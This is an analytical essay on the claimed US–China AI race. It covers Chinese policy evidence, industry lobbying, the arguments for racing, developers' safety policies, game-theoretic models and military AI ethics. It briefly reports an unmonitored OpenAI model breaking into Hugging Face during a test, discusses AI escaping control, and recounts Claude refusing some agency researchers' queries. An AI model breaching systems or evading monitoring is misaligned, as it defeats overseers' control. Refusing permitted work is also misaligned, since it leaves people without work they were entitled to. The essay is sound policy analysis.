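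The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate about China's aims, a sceptic makes this point about top leaders' first use of the term, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that translation for a 2017 government plan but doubts it for the 2026 plan, because the new plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models. This is a good reason to think the drafters meant AGI, but it is little evidence of how much they care about it. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China suggests that the plan's use of the word "explore" may reflect doubt that scaling up today's models is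 the only route to AGI, or reluctance to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest case that China is serious about AGI. In its account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as saying AGI is a certainty and the ultimate goal is superintelligence. This is reasonable evidence about Alibaba but weaker evidence about the government, since Wu also has cloud computing to sell and state computing centres would be just as useful for factory software.

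Several other analysts think the Chinese government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, which they call diffusion. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the new five-year plan prioritises practical applications over an exclusive focus on the frontier. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the plan largely repeats the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, often nearly word for word. The revenue of two Chinese AI companies also fits this reading. The Cipher Brief reports that Zhipu earns more than 60 per cent of its revenue from deploying AI for businesses, and MiniMax roughly 70 per cent from selling access to its models abroad.

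Although Beijing gives priority to diffusion, its plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan also gives priority to what the armed forces call "intelligentised" warfare, which Janes describes as an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. China could therefore be in a military AI race without being in a race to AGI.

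China's present emphasis on diffusion may also be partly forced. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. A company that cannot get enough advanced chips has good reason to focus on cheap models and useful products, whatever it would do with more chips. The evidence for diffusion is therefore a good guide to what China is doing now, but a poorer guide to what it would do if the shortage ended or AGI began to look close.

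Observers have also underestimated Chinese AI. According to American Affairs, too many Americans believed that China could only copy before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It adds that the reaction to R1 then overstated DeepSeek's technical advances.

### Who uses the race claim, and for what

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, and three colleagues examined the American side of the story in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). One of them summarised much of the research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They trace the fear of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began to cite that fear when they wanted something from Washington:

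- **Lighter regulation.** Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), his prepared notes also warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.
- **Military contracts.** Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.
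- **Export controls.** In 2021 a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and made up largely of industry insiders called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Amodei later argued for stricter controls too.

The Biden administration used the race mainly to justify restricting China, and the Trump administration has used it to justify deregulation. AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), though much of it was presumably unrelated to China. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes one trade association's leader calling a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China".

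Some uses of the claim are hard to take seriously. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) reports a theory in Washington that Chinese propaganda is responsible for part of the American opposition to data centres. Experts told him it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the backlash, and that its state media were more likely exploiting an existing quarrel.

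Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, arguing that Americans and their associates have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

The lobbying research shows who repeated the claim and what they stood to gain, but it cannot by itself establish whether the claim is true, since a company can profit from true statements as well as false ones. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people involved are sincere and have legitimate concerns. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real but disputes that it is a decisive race for AGI.

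A speaker's motive affects how much a statement should change anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing for AGI. An American company that is fighting regulations would say China was racing 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. The company's statement should raise the official's estimate only to about 33 per cent. Pointing out the company's motive shows that its statement is weak evidence, not that the statement is false. Stronger evidence, which would appear 60 per cent of the time if China were racing and 10 per cent of the time if it were not, should raise the estimate from 30 to 72 per cent.

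Chinese sources deserve the same skepticism. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) accuses Americans of hyping a Chinese threat, which a state outlet would print whether or not it were true. But the article relies on reporting by *Wired*, which readers can check for themselves, that a group with technology-industry backers used an influence campaign to stoke fear of China.

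### What good evidence of a race would be

People who say that China is racing may mean that it wants AGI, that it is pouring resources into getting there first, or that it would keep developing AI if American developers stopped. House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument against a moratorium depends only on the last claim. Chinese companies with no interest in AGI might continue because they have products to sell, so evidence that China favours diffusion does not refute him. A warning that China will seize a decisive strategic advantage needs much more support, including some reason to think China is trying to build the systems that would provide one.

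Good evidence would be something costly that a country would be unlikely to do unless it were racing.

| Possible sign of a race | What is public |
|---|---|
| The state concentrates scarce chips and power in one AGI project | Outsiders can see large data centres, but not what runs inside them |
| Leading laboratories stop publishing research and releasing models | Mostly visible, and Chinese companies still release many open models |
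| Developers give up revenue or skip safety tests to catch up after an American advance | Release dates are public, but the decisions behind them mostly are not |
| Leaders privately order officials to reach AGI first | Almost nothing |

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see neither that level of secrecy nor comparable controls on technology in AI today. They add that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling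 to the United States because of security concerns. A secret project could explain this, but fear of arrest or poaching could explain it equally well.

There is no publicly known Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project. How reassuring that is depends on how likely outsiders would be to notice one. If they had an even chance of noticing, the fact that they haven't should lower the official's estimate from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, but a frontier AI project would need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than fermentation tanks. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is still much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Satellites could settle the argument over the missile gap because missile sites are recognisable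 from above, whereas a data centre training a superintelligence may look the same as one serving a shopping app.

Governments can also create the evidence they later cite. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe how people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then treat those measures as proof of the race. DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. American officials took its success as a reason to tighten the rules, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the rules had failed. China's drive for self-reliance in chips is similarly ambiguous, since a country would want its own chips if it were preparing to race for AGI, but also if its main supplier had begun to cut it off.

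## The argument for accelerating in order to get there first

A government that doubts whether China is racing for AGI today may still want its own developers to speed up, so that they will be ahead if a race begins. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. We would use that advantage better than our rival would.
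4. Working faster will speed us up more than it speeds up the rival.
5. We will be able to control what we build.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should put only 33 per cent on all of them being true. The premises probably aren't independent, because an AI that could overwhelm a rival's armed forces would also be unusually hard to control. Anyone who is confident that AI will give such an advantage should therefore be less confident that it can be controlled.

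### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the starkest version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose this view in *Against racing to AGI*. They quote Aschenbrenner as capturing its essence and note that his essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington.

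Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. This was its top recommendation, according to MeriTalk. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission proposed no specific investment strategy. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". His case relies mainly on the premises that somebody will build AGI and that being first matters.

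*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) also describes a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race, but the prize is different. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". This is an argument for having more chips, companies and customers than China, and it would apply even if nobody ever built AGI. Axios (2025) summarised the plan as permission for the industry to move as fast as it wanted. Trump's later remark that "whoever wins AI wins" is closer to Aschenbrenner's claim.

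Chinese leaders have put more emphasis on self-reliance than on reaching AGI first. China's 2017 AI plan did call for a first-mover advantage, but when Xi Jinping addressed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, he stressed practical applications and home-grown chips and software, a policy that makes sense whoever reaches AGI first.

### Would someone build it anyway?

If very powerful AI is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually. The argument for accelerating needs the stronger claim that a rival would build it about as soon even if we slowed down. This claim is doubtful for China, whose developers appear to make up for part of their chip shortage by distilling American models. If American progress slowed, they would have weaker models to copy.

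Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would need so many resources that only rich states that control data centres and chip factories could build it. That makes its development harder to call inevitable, since a handful of governments could decide against it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way in 2025, but they worry that a government racing to beat its rival may persuade the rival to start racing too. A public promise to achieve "global dominance" is the kind of evidence that could persuade it.

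### What would the leader gain?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. The American lead of about seven months looks more like a gap of one or two levels, unless progress becomes much faster.

Earlier leads did not last either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and in that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and built its own bomb. The space race is an even worse precedent for the White House, because the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit and gained no lasting advantage from either.

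Supporters of racing can reply that AI may soon do its own research, and the leader could then advance through many levels of capability before its rival caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make losing control of the leading systems more likely, and a state that had lost control of its AI could not use its lead. They also suggest that slow progress in robotics could delay turning a research lead into weapons.

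Unless a lead keeps growing by itself, it will last only if the leader uses sabotage, coercion or conquest to stop its rival from catching up. Someone who wants to race for a permanent advantage may therefore be committed to using one of these later, and would need a separate justification for it.

### Would our speed help the rival?

Acceleration widens a lead only if the rival doesn't gain as much from it. Suppose extra spending lets American developers reach some capability six months sooner, and theft and distillation let Chinese developers reach it three months sooner. The American lead grows by three months, but everyone has six months less to prepare for the technology. If China responds by spending more and gains another three months, the lead doesn't grow at all.

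Theft of AI models is a serious possibility. Researchers at RAND have proposed five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand top-priority operations by the best-equipped states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three and think that reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. Katzke and Futerman argue that better security would create a different problem, because rivals who can't keep pace with an American project by stealing its results have a stronger reason to attack it.

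### Who would use it better?

A government concerned only with its own security does not need this premise, because it would fear domination by any rival. But Beijing can then make the same argument about Washington. To persuade anyone else, a government has to show that its own victory would be better for the world than its rival's.

Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. The few people controlling a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as foreigners, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in how the system was used.

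American presidents have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945 without using them to seize power. But nobody can govern a country with nuclear weapons, so a president who wanted to seize power would still need soldiers and officials to obey illegal orders. Capable AI could do much of their work, and it would refuse illegal orders only if its designers had succeeded in making it do so.

### Could the winner control it?

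The recent evidence is discouraging. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what it could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes and uses about 20 per cent extra compute. American developers could use that much compute for monitoring and stay far ahead of China in compute, but it would hurt them more in competition with each other.

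In October, OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully follow its published description of how they should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* responds to worries about control with "defense in depth", which means using several layers of protection, including isolated test environments, alignment tests and monitoring. This is sensible because no single layer has to be perfect, but the layers help less if one mistaken estimate of a model's abilities leads a company to relax several of them at once. These weaknesses are a reason to distrust a developer's confidence that it could control a superintelligence it has not yet built, though they don't prove that nobody could.

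The best argument for speed is that safety researchers need capable models to study, and may eventually be able to use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, they add that testing a model for danger is useful only if its developer can stop when the results are bad, which is harder in a race.

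### A careful company at the frontier

Some developers make the argument about other companies instead of other countries. They say powerful AI is coming anyway, so the world is safer if a careful company works at the frontier than if it leaves that work to careless ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company working alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A careful company with a 10 per cent chance then enters the race, and each is equally likely to win. The overall chance falls to 15 per cent. But the new competition may make both companies hurry. If it raises each company's chance of disaster by more than a third, the overall chance rises above its original 20 per cent, and the careful company's entry has made a disaster more likely.

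Anthropic used similar reasoning when it rewrote its voluntary safety rules in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it acknowledges that this had not happened yet. PC Gamer quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protection.

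An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
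| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors. The appendix requires no delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, although that may be the most dangerous situation of all. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and both it and OpenAI paused some work later that year.

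The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a narrower clause. If another developer builds or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of risk. It may do so only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
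- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it, and by August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole framework. The clause is still stricter than Anthropic's approach in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to wait until a competitor has been careless. Anthropic gave up an unconditional commitment because it expected competitors to be careless.

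OpenAI's condition about overall risk is easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who already has a careless company's model may gain little from a second one. But each company could lose control of its own system. If two companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control, there is a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one will. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards against loss of control.

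### If AI is decisive enough to race for

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these same assumptions make a race disastrous:

- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat nuclear-armed states would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped. It would probably also have to emerge from a very rapid jump in capability, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and a rapid jump leaves little time to develop controls.
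- **War.** China or Russia might expect to lose its nuclear deterrent and attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited.
- **Concentrated power.** Even if the project succeeded, it would threaten democracy in the country that won.

They concede that the danger of war could be avoided in three ways. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide its project, though the scale of the work makes that unlikely. Or the rivals might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Rendall and colleagues describe a less direct path to war, in which an AI race worsens existing tensions and makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

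Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. But this threshold depends on valuing racing alone at only 2, and anyone who trusted their own government with superintelligence would value it much more highly.

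Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin instead with a prisoner's dilemma and then adjust the payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | The case for racing | After their objections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But by their own numbers, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

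Their argument also depends on the claim that racing changes what the rival does. If a country's decision to race makes its rival certain to race too, the country gets 1 by racing, and it does better to hold back if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival would then hold back as well. If its decision has no effect on the rival, it never does better by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but Dung is a co-author, so this is not fully independent support.

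Defenders of racing have several good replies. Katzke and Futerman treat awareness of superintelligence as something rivals either have or lack, but a government might gain it two years before its rival does and race to finish before the rival begins. They also assume that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, and the leading developers in 2026 sell their most advanced models as commercial products. If neither country can check that the other is holding back, an assurance game can still end in a race.

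Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a country would race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will race. The answer can change if loss of control means human extinction. If China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of any superintelligence it built, holding back carries a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. Racing is then better only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as domination. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took the extreme view that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any risk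 of ending humanity.

The reply that best fits the Action Plan is that the United States can benefit from leading in AI without gaining a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and argue only against a race to superintelligence. A lead in markets and technical standards would be unlikely to provoke a nuclear power into attacking, but it also would not justify a serious risk of catastrophe. A politician who says the winner takes everything cannot also assume the race is no more dangerous than ordinary competition.

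### "If we do not, someone worse will"

This moral argument is older than the AI race. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Someone who cares only about consequences would say that George should obviously accept. Williams thinks this is not obvious, because people are specially responsible for what they do themselves.

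Even if only consequences matter, the argument works under fairly strict conditions:

- Somebody else really would do much the same thing about as soon. A company that adds one more competitor to a race has not replaced anybody.
- The other person or company would be worse, and the evidence for this is better than the speaker's good opinion of himself.
- The better actor goes on behaving better under competitive pressure.
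- No safer course would do as much good, such as pressing for rules that bind everyone.
- The actor stops if the reason for taking part disappears, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project.

AI developers will find it hard to show that they meet these conditions. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. OpenAI promises that if a careless competitor's conduct leads it to adjust its safeguards, it will still be more protective than that competitor. Each company is judging itself, and outsiders cannot see enough of its internal workings to check.

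The argument also cannot excuse every kind of act. A hired killer cannot defend himself by proving that another killer would have taken the job. Developing AI is different, because it exposes people to a risk without singling out a victim. People have little reason to complain about a careful company's work if it really lowers the risk that everyone faces, but the company cannot use the carelessness of others as a defence if its work raises that risk.

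The argument also becomes circular when every company uses it, because each can cite the others as its reason to continue, even if all of them would rather stop. That makes the argument as much a reason to seek an agreement as to build. Anthropic accepts part of this, saying that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to oversee all the leading developers.

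## Military AI and the ethics of preparing for war

Armed forces can also argue that a rival will build a technology whatever they do. The argument is stronger for them than for companies, because a government owes its people protection from attack. *Jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war, is a proposed set of rules on what a state may do in peacetime to provide that protection. Harry van der Linden, one of the philosophers who developed the idea, asked how states should prepare so that they start, fight and end any war justly.

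### Why the usual rules start too late

*Jus ad bellum* governs the decision to go to war, and *jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law, governs how war is fought. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that these two bodies of law leave peacetime preparation largely unregulated, including weapons development, the positioning of forces, intelligence work and training.

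AI makes the gap more serious because engineers settle in advance some questions that soldiers used to settle in battle. Lubin imagines a drone fleet, Emberstrike, trained on fighting in open countryside. Over a crowded city, it flags people repairing rooftop antennas as threats. A human has to approve each strike, but so many alerts come in that commanders begin approving them without proper checks. The unlawful killings happen during the war, but their main cause is a choice of training data made years earlier.

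Some existing law applies in peacetime. Massing troops on a border may be an illegal threat of force under the UN Charter, and the International Criminal Court can prosecute leaders for planning a war of aggression. Neither rule does much to address a badly designed targeting system. A war crime requires a connection to an armed conflict, and careless engineering would almost never meet the thresholds for crimes that courts can prosecute in peacetime, such as genocide.

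Roger Wertheimer, a philosopher whom Lubin quotes, suspects that writers on *jus ante bellum* started with policies they liked and then called them principles to give them the prestige of just-war theory. His suspicion is fair, because *jus ante bellum* has no settled meaning. But whatever term philosophers use, a state that fields something like Emberstrike has done wrong before any fighting starts.

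### Legal review of new weapons

The most relevant existing rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a weapon that cannot be aimed at a particular military target would fail this review because it would break the rule of discrimination.

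Lubin finds the rule weak in practice. The United States, India, Iran and Israel are not among the protocol's 174 parties, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty binds states that have not joined. Only a few governments have publicly acknowledged carrying out reviews. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy and discloses the process but not the results. It is also unclear whether the duty covers software that only sorts intelligence or recommends targets.

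An AI system may behave differently after an update or in a new place, unlike a rifle, which a reviewer can approve once because it will work the same way next year. Emberstrike, for example, might deserve approval for open country but not for a city. Reviewers would have to approve such a system for stated conditions and review it again whenever the conditions or the software changed.

Article 36 review also covers only whether *using* a weapon would be legal. A state's weapons could pass every review and still frighten its neighbours into rushing out their own.

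### Testing weapons without alarming rivals

In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) accept that a state may build weapons that use AI to find or choose targets, since other states are working on them too. They propose that the state has a duty to test these weapons rigorously and review their legality before fielding them, and a duty to develop them in a way that does not lead other states to field theirs untested.

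The first duty responds to two common faults in AI systems. They tend to be brittle, which means they fail outside the conditions they were built for, and they often cannot explain their output in terms an operator understands. Regan and Davidovic want armed forces to:

- keep testing a system for as long as it is in service, and test it again before using it somewhere new;
- prefer data from real conditions to simulations when the risks are high;
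- begin with a few low-risk tasks and add others gradually, as hospitals do with junior doctors;
- compare the system with a human or a simpler machine doing the same job.

Nobody can test every situation a weapon will meet, so designers should also try to make it fail harmlessly.

For the second duty, Regan and Davidovic advise governments to avoid boasting of a decisive advantage or declaring an "AI arms race". They also suggest that states share information about how they test systems and shut down those that go wrong. Sharing this information could help an enemy build more reliable weapons, and a state would have to weigh that risk against the danger of an enemy with unreliable ones.

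They also hope that a public promise to test can act as a "costly signal", one that an insincere government would be reluctant to send. Their example is the set of ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. This seems optimistic, because publishing principles takes little effort and a rival cannot see whether the tests take place. A later government can also change course with a single memo, as the second Trump administration came close to doing.

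### The duty to prepare

The political philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that a state may keep an army because the army protects people's fundamental rights. If she is right, a government fails its citizens if it lets its forces fall far behind. For example, if an enemy had drones that coordinated their attacks faster than human gunners could react, a government that could have built automated defences and chose not to would have wronged both its soldiers and the civilians they protect.

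Visible strength may also deter an enemy from starting a war. George Washington told Congress in 1790 that being prepared for war was one of the most effective ways to preserve peace. Such preparation is anticipatory, but it takes much less evidence to justify than a preventive attack does, because an air-defence battery harms nobody until someone attacks.

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) extends the argument to AGI. He wants the military profession to help the "Free World" win the race to AGI while averting the dangers that even the winner would face. This argument is much weaker than the one for air defence because it relies on most of the premises of the argument for accelerating, including that the winner could control the AGI it built.

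A duty to protect people supports having enough military power to protect them, which is less than dominance. Military planners can reply that nobody knows how much is enough when the technology changes every few months, so a wide lead over rivals is prudent. That is reasonable for one state, but its rival will want a wide lead too, and they cannot both have one.

Kant objected to standing armies because their constant readiness provokes other states to arm. AI may worsen this security dilemma, because rivals cannot count a state's AI capabilities the way they count its tanks, and any estimate soon goes out of date.

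Another objection is that leaders will go to war more easily if machines take the risks. In survey experiments, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support the use of force with drones than with ground troops. But leaders can also find it easier to hold back when an attack destroys a machine than when it kills a pilot. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

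The objection that preparation crowds out testing has the best recent evidence, and most of it comes from the Pentagon.

### Military AI strategy in Washington and Beijing

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration calls the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy to its senior leaders. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". The department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not say whether "alignment" meant the goals of the AI or agreement among officials, but he wanted speed to come first either way. Among his orders were these:

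- The department should be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials should eliminate "blockers", a list that includes test and evaluation, and weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Contracts for AI services should permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

There is a serious argument for this. Soldiers who wait two years for a certified system may get one that is already obsolete. Hegseth asked for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days, which is also a kind of testing. It may be the best kind for a model that drafts reports or plans deliveries, because mistakes do little harm and users notice them.

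It is a poor way to test a weapon, because operators would discover some mistakes by killing the wrong people. One of the strategy's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The strategy does not set a slower schedule for such uses. A 30-day deadline also leaves little time to repeat the tests that Regan and Davidovic want after each major change. The department's own directives appear to be the basis for American legal reviews of weapons, so the board might be able to waive the reviews too, although Hegseth did not mention them.

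He gave no estimate of either risk, so his claim that delay is more dangerous than imperfection is only an assertion. It may be true of some systems and false of others. The strategy also does what Regan and Davidovic warn against by referring to "the AI arms race" and "Military AI Dominance". The Department of War's public announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promises to make the United States the "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force".

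China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligentised" warfare, which relies heavily on AI, was on the horizon. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds, forcing commanders to leave more decisions to machines. They followed American programmes closely and saw AI as a chance to overtake a stronger opponent.

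Other Chinese writing is more cautious. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. Some also feared that AI would escalate a crisis. These experts do not set policy, but their articles suggest that each side has people who would welcome slower deployment if they thought the other side would also slow down.

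### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" soon caused a conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using in classified systems. The company would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let him bar both the department and military contractors from using its products in defence work. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

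Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, described the restrictions more broadly in a television interview on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's suppliers are weapons developers. His position can also be defended with the democratic argument that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how a country fights. But the department could have followed that principle by buying from another company. The designation also stopped other companies from using Claude in their work for the department.

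Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence was that Claude had refused to answer some researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment.

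The exclusion was anticipatory. The majority held that the law required only a capacity to cause harm, not hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought the statute required malice. Walzer rejects capacity alone as a justification for war. The standard is easier to defend when a buyer applies it to a supplier, because exclusion harms the supplier's business but doesn't kill anyone.

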